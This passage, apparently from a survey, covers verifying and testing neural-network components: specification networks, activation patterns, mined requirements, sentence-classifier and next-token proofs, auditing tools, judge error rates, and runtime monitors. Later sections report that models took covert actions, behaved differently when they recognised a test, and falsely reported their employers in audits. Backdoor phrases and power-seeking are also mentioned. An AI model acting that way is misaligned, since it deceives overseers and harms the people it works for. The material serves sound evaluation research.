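where f is the network that controls the car. A verifier gives the same picture x to both networks and searches for one where g answers "yes" and f does not brake. To the verifier, the two networks are just one larger set of equations, so existing methods still work. Xie and colleagues needed only modest changes to the verifier Marabou.

They tested the method on MNIST digits and ten kinds of German traffic sign, with 2,200 verification tasks in total. The networks were tiny. For the first property in the table, the traffic-sign classifiers had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each, the specification networks had three of 5 each, and the images were only 16 by 16 pixels.

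| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If the specification network recognises a class, the classifier gives that class | refuted, one timeout | proved |
| If a picture resembles the training data, the classifier is confident in its answer | refuted | refuted |
| Two networks give nearly the same outputs | refuted | refuted |

The proofs account for only 50 of the 2,200 tasks. Xie and colleagues did not train the classifiers to satisfy any of these properties, and suspect that the traffic-sign proofs succeeded because the pictures had low resolution.

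The second property is meant to avoid counterexamples that are meaningless noise, which requirements covering every possible input often produce. Its specification network is an autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. Autoencoders tend to reconstruct pictures poorly when they are unlike the training data, so the property covers only pictures with a small reconstruction error. Xie and colleagues display counterexamples that look much more like digits than those they found without this condition, when they could find none that resembled the original data.

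The verifier proves that f brakes whenever g recognises a stop sign. To conclude that f brakes for all stop signs, the engineer has to trust that g recognises all of them. The proof does not cover any sign that g misses, and if g always answered "no", the property would be true for every f. A counterexample shows that f and g disagree but not which one is wrong, a problem that also arises when a tester compares several networks.

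If g were good enough to define a stop sign, the car could use g instead of f, although a specification network might be too slow for use in a car. The job of g is also simpler, since it only has to recognise a single object and doesn't have to steer. But the verifier has to analyse g along with f, which at present requires g to be very small, and a very small network is unlikely to recognise stop signs better than f does.

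#### Reading the road from inside the network

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to avoid analysing most of a large network. Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied an Audi network that takes camera images and outputs the next point and direction for a car to follow. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far left when the road bends right.

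They trained a small extra network, the characterizer, to recognise a right bend from the values of neurons near the end of the Audi network rather than from the picture. The verifier therefore only has to analyse the characterizer and the last few layers of the Audi network. It checks whether any values of those neurons could make the characterizer report a right bend while the Audi network's output points far left.

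Some combinations of neuron values never arise from real pictures, so Cheng and colleagues limited each neuron to the range of values it produced on the training data. That data came from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. Sometimes they also had to limit the difference between neighbouring neurons. The proof holds only while the values stay within these limits, so a monitor has to check the values as the car drives.

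With these limits, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight there, and suspected a weakness in the network itself. For some other conditions, they could not build a useful characterizer. One for detecting traffic in neighbouring lanes did little better than chance. They explain that a network tends to discard information not needed for its output, so the last layers may no longer contain it.

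The proof assumes that the characterizer is right about every possible picture. Cheng and colleagues also considered the case where it is sometimes wrong. Let γ be the probability that a picture shows a right bend but the characterizer fails to report it. The safety claim then holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network behaves safely on all the pictures used to train the characterizer.

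This figure can make the guarantee look stronger than it is. If 10% of pictures show right bends and the characterizer misses 1% of those, γ is 0.001 and the guarantee is 99.9%, but the proof still doesn't cover one in every 100 pictures of right bends. An engineer also has to estimate γ from labelled test pictures, so the limits of testing from the previous section apply to the proof too.

The characterizer and the steering output also depend on the same earlier layers. If those layers encode a right bend as a left one, the characterizer may detect no right bend while the network steers left. P excludes that picture, so it would not violate the property. The proof mainly shows that the last layers respond consistently to the earlier layers' output.

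### Patterns of neuron activity

The network's own neurons can also serve as the specification, without a second network. Pictures of the same digit can differ greatly in their pixels and still activate many of the same neurons. Geng, Le and colleagues use this to define a region for each digit. For every neuron, they count the share of the digit's training images that activate it. They then choose a threshold δ and build a pattern:

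- if the share is at least δ, the neuron must be active;
- if the share is at most 1 − δ, the neuron must be inactive;
- otherwise, the neuron may be in either state.

An activation pattern can cover more inputs than small regions around individual examples. In the two-ReLU network from earlier, r = ReLU(x) and s = ReLU(x − 0.5). Suppose x = 0.1 and x = 0.45 are two examples of the same class. Regions of radius 0.05 around them cover 0.05 to 0.15 and 0.4 to 0.5. In both examples r is active and s is inactive, and that pattern covers everything between 0 and 0.5.

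A lower δ puts more neurons into the pattern, so fewer images follow it. The table gives the total results for all ten digits on the 10,000 MNIST test images.

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

For the digit 1 and δ = 0.99, Geng and colleagues used Marabou to prove that the network answers 1 for every possible input that follows the pattern. They report that 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%) follow it, while none fall within the regions around the training images. They describe the pattern as a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. They also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits at δ = 0.99, although at δ = 1.00 they could construct such inputs for every pair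 of digits.

The coverage is a large improvement, but the proof shows only that every picture with the same pattern gets the same answer from the network. Finding out whether a new picture follows the pattern requires running the network on it, which already gives that answer. The proof doesn't show that the picture really is a 1. The evidence for that comes from testing, where none of the 8,865 test images of other digits followed the pattern for 1. By the 3/n rule, at most about one in 3,000 pictures of other digits would follow it, as long as future pictures resemble the MNIST test set. This limit doesn't apply if someone deliberately alters a 7 until it follows the pattern for 1.

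Requiring inputs to follow a pattern can also make a false robustness property true. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST cases with known counterexamples from VNN-COMP 2021. When they required the altered picture to follow the pattern as well, with δ = 0.99, Marabou proved all seven for changes of up to 0.05 and six for changes of up to 0.3. On seven similar CIFAR-10 cases, with δ = 0.90, it proved three for changes of up to 0.12, although here it only had to rule out one particular wrong class. The new P excludes the known counterexamples because they break the pattern, but the networks are unchanged and an attacker can still use those counterexamples.

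#### Smaller patterns

A pattern often includes neurons that the proof does not need. Geng and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing them makes the region larger. Their basic method drops neurons from the pattern one at a time and uses Marabou to check whether the property still holds. If it does, the neuron stays out.

They illustrate the gain on one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, using the head-on encounters for which "weak left" is the correct advisory.

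| How P is defined | Share of the "weak left" region covered |
|---|---|
| Neighbourhoods of three examples | 4.23% |
| Pattern shared by the three examples | 10.61% |
| Pattern learned from the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern after removing unneeded neurons | 32.43% |

On a network with five inputs, even the best pattern covers only a third of the region. Verifying the patterns was impractical for VGG-19, a large image classifier, so Geng and colleagues could only estimate which neurons matter, using adversarial examples.

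### Requirements mined from data

*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) generates complete properties, including the required output, for networks that help run computer systems, such as those that manage data traffic. It trains a decision tree on labelled data. The tree sorts inputs by asking a series of questions, such as whether the third input value is above 0.7, and each sequence of answers defines a box of inputs. The box becomes P, and Q is the most common label in the box or, for numerical outputs, a range around the average.

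Jin and colleagues tested the mined requirements on held-out data. The table shows how many of these data points fell within some requirement's P, and how many of those also satisfied its Q.

| Task | Inputs | Author of the requirements | Points covered | Covered points that satisfy Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a spiral | 2 | AutoSpec | 100% | 99.3% |
| Predicting a base station's data traffic | 4 | people | 41.5% | 89.6% |
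| Predicting a base station's data traffic | 4 | AutoSpec | almost 100% | 71.9% |
| Detecting network intrusions | 78 | AutoSpec | 100% | almost 100% |
| Identifying a radio beam | 4,096 | AutoSpec | 100% | 43.2% |

The experts' rules for predicting data traffic followed simple trends. For example, given recent values of 0, 2, 4 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 9, the network should predict 8. These rules covered less than half of the data but were usually right. The experts could not write any rules for the tasks with 78 and 4,096 inputs.

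These percentages measure the accuracy of the requirements rather than of a network. In 28% of the covered traffic data, the true value violated AutoSpec's requirement, so a network that predicted every value perfectly would fail verification. For the radio beams, the requirements were wrong more often than right. AutoSpec also doesn't always beat simpler methods. Dividing the range of each of the four traffic inputs into ten equal parts gave requirements that were right for 77.6% of the points they covered, although this method ran out of time on the larger tasks.

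Jin and colleagues attach a statistical guarantee to each requirement. With 50,000 data points, a requirement that is 97% accurate on the data has a true accuracy of at least 96.45%, with 95% confidence. But they count every point outside a requirement's box as correct. A requirement whose box contains 1% of the data would therefore score at least 99%, even if it were wrong about every point inside. The calculation also assumes that someone chose the requirement before looking at the data, whereas AutoSpec derives it from the same data.

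AutoSpec's requirements did help find faults. Jin and colleagues used them to check a small network that predicts data traffic, and found a case where traffic had been rising steadily but the network predicted a sharp drop. An engineer can recognise this prediction as suspicious without trusting the requirement that exposed it.

The approach works best when there are few inputs and each has a clear meaning. A pedestrian detector's inputs are individual pixels, and a box that limits each pixel separately describes a pedestrian poorly. The result for 4,096 inputs suggests that the mined requirements would often be wrong.

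### Errors inherited from the data

All of the learned substitutes will give a wrong or incomplete specification if their data are wrong or incomplete. Suppose that nobody in a collection of street pictures uses a wheelchair. An image generator trained on it will probably never draw a wheelchair user, a specification network may not recognise one, and neuron patterns will reflect only people on foot. The detector may have learned from the same pictures, in which case it could pass every check and still miss wheelchair users.

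Jin and colleagues accept that noisy or biased data can produce false requirements, and that the guarantees may fail if conditions in use differ from those in the data. They reply that experts also make mistakes and overlook cases. Their experiment supports this, since about a tenth of the covered traffic data broke the experts' rules. But experts are less likely to make the same mistakes as the network, because their mistakes come from a different source. For example, an expert can think of wheelchairs without having seen the training pictures.

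Jin and colleagues also suggest keeping only the requirements that prove accurate on held-back data. This removes rules that arose by chance in a small sample, but it cannot detect an error that is present throughout the dataset, because the held-back data contain it too.

Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data from the component, and preferably giving it a different design. This is a stronger remedy because a scene missing from one collection may be present in the other. But different collections can have the same gaps if the people who made them had similar habits, such as photographing mostly in good weather. As with separately written programs, an engineer can't assume that the two networks' errors are independent.

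This work does reveal some errors in the data. Geng, Le and colleagues found test images that followed the pattern of a digit other than their label. They judged that some of the labels were wrong, because the images also look like the other digit to people. They could find these errors because the network conflicted with the labels. When the component and its learned specification make the same mistake, there is no conflict to investigate, and the verifier returns a proof despite the mistake.

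## How are language-model components verified and tested?

A language model that answers users' requests is even harder to specify than a pedestrian detector, because users can type text of almost any length on any subject and many replies may be acceptable.

Most proofs cover smaller, related problems, such as a classifier that screens sentences or the choice of a single next word. Tests can examine the model's full replies, but the oracle that judges them is often a second language model, which makes mistakes too.

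### Boxes around sentences

The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP come from safeNLP, a benchmark that Casadio and colleagues proposed. Each network sorts sentences into two classes, so an operator could use it to screen requests before they reach a language model. One was trained on questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, which matters because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines when asked. The other was trained on medical queries, where a chatbot could give harmful advice.

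Ladner and colleagues describe how the benchmark turns a sentence into a property.

1. Take a sentence that the classifier should label "positive", such as "Are you a robot?"
2. Produce variants with the same meaning by changing characters, replacing words and having a language model rephrase the whole sentence.
3. Use a network called Sentence-BERT to turn each variant into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for sentences with similar meanings. Here each embedding has 30 numbers.
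4. Find the smallest box that contains all these embeddings. P is "the input lies in the box", and Q is "the classifier answers positive".

The classifiers have only 128 ReLUs each, and their training included attacks on such boxes. The two leading tools settled all 1,080 properties, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to the other 662. So 61% of the boxes contain at least one point that the classifier gets wrong.

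#### Points that are not sentences

Many of these counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence. Suppose two variants had the two-number embeddings (0.1, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.6). The smallest box around them also contains (0.1, 0.6), which neither variant produced. A box in 30 dimensions has 2^30 corners, about a billion, and a set of variants can come close to only a few of them. If the classifier fails near one of the other corners, there may be no text that would cause that failure.

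Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. They split a proof about a whole program into three claims:

- the network satisfies a property of its input and output numbers;
- any network that satisfies this property also behaves correctly on the real objects that the numbers represent;
- any component that behaves correctly on those objects makes the whole program safe.

A network verifier proves only the first claim. For safeNLP, the second claim would require every sentence that means the same as "Are you a robot?" to have an embedding inside the box. Nobody can prove this without a definition of "means the same". The embedding of a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

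When inputs are very simple, an engineer can write the property to exclude meaningless values. For example, if an input can only be "no" or "yes", written as 0 or 1, the property can exclude 0.97. Cordeiro and colleagues warn that verification becomes much harder as the number of options grows, so listing every possible sentence is infeasible.

An engineer can still test a box by checking which sentences fall inside it. The proof covers little of what users will type if many new paraphrases fall outside the box, and the property requires the wrong answer for any sentence inside it that has a different meaning.

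All 1,080 properties require the answer "positive", so a useless filter that flagged every request would satisfy them all. The engineer therefore also needs ordinary accuracy tests on requests that should not be flagged.

### Proofs about the next token

A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, uses the scores to pick one, and adds it to the text. The model represents each token of the text by a fixed list of numbers, so a verifier can check whether the highest-scoring next token stays the same when those numbers change slightly.

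Language models are usually transformers, and their attention layers multiply together values that all depend on the same input. Separate intervals for each value lose this connection. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the verifier CORA, which keeps track of some of it by representing sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus fixed directions, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. For example, take

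- a = 1 + β,
- b = 1 − β,

where β lies between −1 and 1. Each value ranges from 0 to 2, so intervals allow a + b to be anything from 0 to 4. The zonotope records that both values depend on the same β, which gives a + b = 2 exactly.

CORA can pass a zonotope through a linear layer exactly. At a nonlinear step, it uses a linear approximation and adds an interval for the error, so the bounds loosen from layer to layer. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks.

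*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied a related method to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which has 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Computing how the scores for all these tokens respond to a change in the input was intractable, so the method builds its zonotope for a limited number of them. It certified the next token for 20 of 50 samples within a radius of 0.002 around the original embeddings.

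These certificates are not proofs, because they depend on a safety multiplier that may work in experiments but be too small for some other input. With a multiplier of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the samples. Raising it to 2.0 eliminated the unsound results, and the study then found none in 450 checks, which also included a much smaller classifier called BERT-tiny. But those checks used only 150 different samples, each at three radii. Even if all 150 had been certified, under the 3/n rule up to 2% of such certificates could still be wrong.

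The property covers very little text. Changing a word replaces one fixed list of numbers with another, and two tokens' lists usually differ by much more than 0.002, so the region around a prompt probably contains no other prompt. Similarly, the regions around training images of digits contained no test images. Each certificate also covers only one token. A 200-token reply would need 200 certificates, and together they would show only that the reply stays the same, even if it is harmful.

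Duong, Le and Nguyen, who also work on the verifier NeuralSAT, target larger models with *ZonoGPT* (2026). They describe it as a step towards an abstract domain for large GPT models, a way to represent sets of values that a verifier can pass through the network. Better bounds would let a verifier cover bigger models and wider regions, but the engineer would still have to specify which replies are acceptable.

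### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

The methods above calculate with a network's weights without using an explanation of what those weights do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues first worked out how a network performs its task, then used that explanation to shorten a proof about its accuracy.

One study proved lower limits on the accuracy of small transformers at Max-of-K, a task in which the network reads K numbers and must output the largest. The transformers had a single attention layer and none of the other layers that large language models have. The proofs allowed for some errors by guaranteeing only a minimum accuracy, such as a correct answer on at least 90% of all lists.

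The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list. If each list has four numbers, and each number has 64 possible values, that takes 64⁴ (about 17 million) runs. Lists of ten would take more than 10¹⁸.

An explanation of how the network works can make the proof much shorter. Suppose the network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number that gets the most. For each possible largest number, we can then work out which smaller numbers would interfere most with the correct answer. If the network still answers correctly in that worst case, it answers correctly on every list with the same largest number. Comparing each of the 64 numbers with each of the others takes about 4,000 comparisons.

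*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the result as a program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case limit on performance. Because the program checks everything against the weights, the limit holds even when the explanation is bad, but it is then too low to be useful. Gross and colleagues could therefore also use the limits to grade explanations, and more faithful explanations gave tighter limits.

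The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was what they call compounding structureless errors. Real weights never match an explanation exactly, and the proof has to allow for the largest error the mismatch could cause. If 100 leftover terms can each shift a score by 0.01 in either direction, the worst-case shift is 1, but the typical shift is only about 0.1 if their signs are random. They suggest using typical-case estimates in future, which would weaken the guarantee. They also couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about how the network copies a number, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks from the proofs.

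Max-of-K is also unusually easy to specify, because the possible inputs form a known, finite list and a one-line formula gives the correct answer. Even if someone explained a large language model equally well, a proof about its replies would still need a precise standard for which replies are correct.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Another proposal is to specify what the system may do to the world instead of what it may say. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set this out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Seshia is one of the authors, as is Clark Barrett, who helped build Reluplex. Their approach needs

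- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings,
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable,
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Bak and Tran's study of the collision-avoidance networks has a small-scale version of each part. The world model is the equations of motion, the specification is that the aircraft never collide, and the verifier is a backward search. For a language model that gives medical advice, the world model would have to predict what patients do with the advice and how their bodies respond.

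Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal proofs of AI safety will not give strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof is about the symbols in a model, so it applies to reality only as far as the model matches it. For threats that involve living cells or human behaviour, he thinks sufficiently accurate models are nowhere near achievable. Even if the model's rules were perfect, predictions would need precise measurements of the starting conditions. He also doubts that people could rely on a proof supplied with a physical device, because they would have to inspect the device to confirm that it matches the proof, and keep inspecting it in case it wears out or someone tampers with it.

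Supporters of the approach reply that the world model need not be exact. It can allow for a range of possible effects, and the proof still applies if the true effect lies in that range. Engineers do something similar when they design a bridge for heavier loads and weaker steel than they expect. The specification can also be limited to particular harms, so nobody has to write down all human values. Dalrymple and colleagues accept results weaker than certainty, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

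These replies address the demand for an exact model, but the wider the range of effects in the model, the fewer actions the verifier can prove safe. If the model includes the possibility that any medical advice might lead a patient to do something dangerous, only a system that gives no medical advice would pass. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can build a model broad enough to include what really happens and narrow enough to allow useful actions. Bak and Tran came close for aircraft, under generous assumptions and within a limited speed range. Nobody has such a model of how people react to what they read, so the approach looks much more promising for AI systems that control well-understood machines than for a general chatbot.

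### Language models as testers

A tester can avoid most of these difficulties by looking at actual replies, but must then find the requests that cause bad ones. People who do this by hand are called red-teamers, and language models can automate much of their work.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used one language model to write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier then checked the replies and flagged tens of thousands as offensive. Each came from a question that someone could type, whereas a counterexample found in a box of embeddings may not correspond to any text.

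They also trained the question writer by rewarding it whenever the classifier flagged a reply. This raised the share of offensive replies but made the questions more alike. DeepXplore's search for failures had a similar problem with images.

Newer tools test a model over whole conversations in which it can also take actions, a practice called automated auditing. Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025.

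1. A person briefly describes a situation, for example that the model works for a company and comes across evidence of fraud.
2. An auditor model plays everyone and everything else in the scene. It writes the user's messages and invents the contents of emails and files, adapting them to what the tested model does.
3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for several kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception.

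Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models, starting from 111 descriptions. In some runs, the tested model reported its simulated employer for "wrongdoing" that was explicitly harmless in the scenario, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. Few people would think to write a property forbidding this, but a person reading the transcript can see that something is wrong.

As with other targeted tests, the share of bad transcripts does not measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. The auditor's invented files may also differ from any the model would process in real use.

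### How often is the judge wrong?

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge by asking it which of two replies was better. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of the replies, GPT-4's verdict stayed consistent in only about 65% of cases.

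GPT-4 is an old model by 2026, and picking the better reply is a different task from spotting misconduct. Anthropic tested judges on spotting misconduct when it released Bloom, another auditing tool, in December 2025. On 40 transcripts that people had also scored, the best judge's scores correlated strongly with the human ones (rank correlation 0.86). But 40 transcripts are too few to show how a judge performs on failures that occur once in a thousand conversations.

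A judge must be very accurate when failures are rare. If a model misbehaves in 100 out of 100,000 conversations, a judge that catches 90% of these failures but also flags 1% of the acceptable conversations would flag 90 failures and 999 acceptable conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 |
| Acceptable conversations | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged conversations, or 8%, are real failures. If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the true failure rate can still be recovered as

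(share flagged − f) / (c − f),

where f is the share of acceptable conversations that the judge flags and c is the share of real failures it catches. With f = 1% and c = 90%, this gives the correct rate of 0.1%. But if the tester wrongly believes that f is 0.9%, the estimate becomes 0.21%, about twice the true rate. To estimate a rare failure rate this way, the tester has to know the judge's false-alarm rate very precisely.

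A person can read the 1,089 flagged conversations and remove the false alarms, which is far less work than reading all 100,000. The ten failures the judge missed are much harder to find, because a person would have to read almost 10,000 unflagged conversations on average to find one. If the judge and the tested model learned from similar text, the judge may have missed some of these failures because both models treat the same harmful reply as normal.

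### Forecasting rare failures

A widely used chatbot may answer billions of requests, many more than anyone can test beforehand. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 tests without a failure only bound the failure rate at about 0.3%, which would still allow millions of failures among billions of replies.

A language model usually picks each token at random according to the scores it assigns, so the same request can lead to different replies. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour, called its elicitation probability. For one specific reply, the tester can calculate this by multiplying the probabilities of the reply's tokens. Testers can then distinguish a request with a one in a million chance of a harmful reply from one with almost no chance, even if neither produces that reply during the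 tests. The elicitation probability serves the same purpose as the safety margin in a driving simulation, which measures how close a test came to failure.

The forecast concerns the most dangerous request in a set. Let p be the largest elicitation probability among n requests. As n grows, the set is likely to include worse requests, so p rises. Jones and colleagues use a result from the statistics of extreme values which suggests that, for large n,

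−ln p ≈ C · n^(−k),

where C and k are positive constants that the tester estimates from the highest probabilities in the tests. The table gives an invented example in which −ln p halves whenever the number of requests grows tenfold. The tester measures the first two rows and forecasts the others.

| Requests | −ln p | Largest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
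| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 37% |

A tester who sampled one reply to each of the first 1,000 requests would probably see no failures. But among a million requests, the tester should expect at least one to produce the harmful reply more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. The model behaviours they forecast included helping with dangerous chemistry and trying to gain power.

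The method gives much more detail than the 3/n rule, but it also assumes that the pattern among the worst test requests continues among untested requests. If someone has trained the model to misbehave on one secret phrase, and no test request comes close to it, the forecast will miss this danger. The test requests must also come from the same source as the real ones. Attackers who keep rewording a request until it works are a different source, so they may find a failure much sooner than forecast.

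### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. This may be false for a language model, because the text of a test can contain signs that the situation is artificial.

Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with OpenAI to test models for covert actions in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). A model acts covertly when it deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The researchers trained OpenAI's model o3 to read and apply written principles against such behaviour, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a broad set of tests.

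But in the reasoning it wrote before answering, the model often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers altered this reasoning to see whether it affected the model's behaviour. The model took fewer covert actions when the reasoning described the situation as a test, and more when it did not. They concluded that recognising the tests might explain part of the drop from 13% to 0.4%, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

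Passing every test can be much weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but recognises 2,700 of them, and its behaviour in those gives no information about how it acts in use. Only 300 tests are then informative, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. In practice the tester doesn't know which tests to discard, because a model can be influenced by signs of a test without mentioning them in its reasoning.

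Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for example by basing them on real conversations. This leaves fewer signs that the scenarios are tests, but newer models may detect signs that older ones missed. Testers therefore have to recheck their scenarios with each new model.

### Acting on a failure

Failures found in tests are easier to act on than clean results, particularly when the requirement is exact, such as a requirement that a model stay within its authorised scope.

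A developer can check whether a model stayed within the scope of its task without defining good behaviour in general. If the task permits changes to one folder and the log records a change to another, the model has exceeded its scope, whatever the purpose of the change. The developer also doesn't need to know the exact failure rate to decide that a model isn't ready. If models tend to behave better when they recognise a test, as o3 did, tests probably understate how often the model would fail in use.

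## Can a verified safeguard cover for an unverified component?

Engineers sometimes want to use a network that nobody can verify and whose tests cannot rule out dangerous failures. They can limit the harm it causes by putting a small, fully specified component between the network and the outside world. In a self-driving car, for example, this component only has to prevent a particular kind of accident, not drive well, so it may be simple enough to verify.

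### The runtime-assurance loop

In a design called runtime assurance, a monitor checks each action the network proposes, and a simple fallback controller takes over when a check fails.

1. The network reads the sensors and proposes an action.
2. The monitor works out where that action could take the system before the next check.
3. If the system would stay within a set of permitted states, it carries out the action.
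4. Otherwise the fallback acts until the monitor accepts a proposal again.

Suppose a car is driving towards a stationary obstacle, the monitor checks once per second, and the fallback slows the car at 5 m/s². Stopping from a speed of v metres per second takes v²/10 metres, so the monitor permits a state only if the obstacle is at least that far away.

| Distance and speed now | Network's proposal | One second later | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
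|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m, 20 m/s | accelerate at 2 m/s² | 49 m, 22 m/s | 48.4 m | accept |
| 49 m, 22 m/s | keep the same speed | 27 m, 22 m/s | 48.4 m | reject and brake |

The brakes then stop the car 0.6 metres short of the obstacle. Accelerating towards it was a bad idea, but the monitor could safely allow it because the brakes could still stop the car a second later.

#### The condition behind the guarantee

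The guarantee holds if no permitted state is an accident and if, from every permitted state, the fallback can keep the system in permitted states from then on. The system starts in a permitted state. At each check, either the monitor accepts an action that keeps the system in permitted states, or the fallback takes over and keeps it there, so the system never reaches an accident. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so the guarantee holds however badly the network behaves.

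When the car brakes for t seconds, it travels vt − 2.5t² metres, and the distance it needs to stop falls by the same amount. A car that has enough room when it starts braking therefore always has enough room. An engineer can check this with a few lines of algebra. For more complicated systems, a verifier may have to check the condition, as in the VNN-COMP benchmark on safety certificates for controllers.

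A monitor with a plausible but badly chosen rule can fail. If it only required the car to stay at least 10 metres from the obstacle, it would accept the second proposal in the table, which leaves 27 metres. The fallback would then need 48.4 metres to stop, so a crash would be unavoidable by the time the monitor rejected a proposal.

The condition also depends on how well the fallback works in practice. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², a car at 22 m/s needs 60.5 metres to stop and hits an obstacle 49 metres away. The engineer can design the monitor for wet roads, but it will then override the network more often on dry ones and could still fail on ice.

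An aircraft can't stop as a car usually can, so its fallback needs room to manoeuvre. In one of the collisions that Bak and Tran found, the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the turn came too late. A monitor with the same range might not have helped, because there may have been no permitted state left when the encounter began.

A monitor without a suitable fallback can only raise an alarm. For example, if the neuron values in the Audi network go outside the bounds assumed in Cheng and colleagues' proof, something else has to drive the car safely.

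#### When the monitor relies on the same perception

The proof for the car concerns its actual distance from the obstacle, but the monitor only has a measurement. If the measurement never exceeds the actual distance by more than 2 metres, the monitor can subtract 2 metres before each check. It would then have rejected the first proposal in the table, because 47 metres is less than 48.4.

This correction doesn't help if the monitor gets its distance measurement from the same camera network that steers the car, and that network misses the obstacle. The monitor's input then shows a clear road, so it accepts every proposal, and the car crashes even though the monitor applied its rule correctly.

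The monitor therefore needs information that doesn't depend on the camera network. The braking system that Dreossi and colleagues simulated had a radar with a range of 30 metres. Suppose the monitor uses that radar, and an obstacle comes into range just after a check. At a constant speed, the car travels v metres before the fallback starts to brake, so a guaranteed stop requires

v + v²/10 ≤ 30.

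The highest speed that satisfies this is about 13 metres per second (29 miles per hour). Above that speed, avoiding the obstacle may again depend on the camera network. A longer-range radar would raise the limit, but it could have faults of its own, and heavy rain might affect both the radar and the camera.

The same design can limit a language model that takes actions on a computer. A permission system that allows changes in only one folder applies an exact rule, and refusing a change is often a safe fallback. But a monitor for the rule "give no harmful advice" has to interpret the model's text, which usually takes another language model that is just as hard to verify.

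### Safety Nets for collision avoidance

When a complete table of correct answers exists, a safeguard can correct the network's mistakes instead of only limiting their effects. Aircraft collision avoidance has such tables, but they are too large for current flight computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory needed for a table-based system at 4 GiB or more, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. A neural network is much smaller but sometimes gives a different advisory from the table.

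A Safety Net combines a network with a small table of corrections. Engineers build it in three steps.

1. Train a network to reproduce the advisories in the full table.
2. Find every input where the network's advisory differs from the table's.
3. Store those inputs with their correct advisories.

In flight, the system looks for the current input among the stored corrections. If it finds a match, it uses the stored advisory; otherwise, it uses the network's. A worse network needs more corrections, but the combined system still agrees with the full table.

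#### Finding the mistakes

Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier version, published in 2021, that used verifiers to find the differences. Its designers divided the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes and checked each box for any point where the network could give a wrong advisory. They started with DeepPoly, a fast tool that computes bounds, and used the complete verifiers Reluplex and Planet on the boxes where DeepPoly was inconclusive. If they could not confirm that the network and the table agreed throughout a box, they stored the table's entries for that box. To keep the problem manageable, they fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only encounters with zero time until loss of vertical separation.

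The 2026 study instead compares the network with the table at every grid point, which requires no formal verifier. Christensen and colleagues applied this comparison to HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems based on early ACAS X prototypes. HCAS issues advisories to turn left or right, and VCAS issues advisories to climb or descend.

The researchers trained and tested each network on its entire table. They wanted it to memorise the table, since the system rounds every input to the nearest grid point before using the corrections or the network. Testing a network on its training data is normally a serious mistake, because the network can memorise that data and still fail on new inputs.

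| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Hidden layers per network | 3 layers of 100 neurons | 5 layers of 100 neurons |
| Average share of grid points the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of all networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

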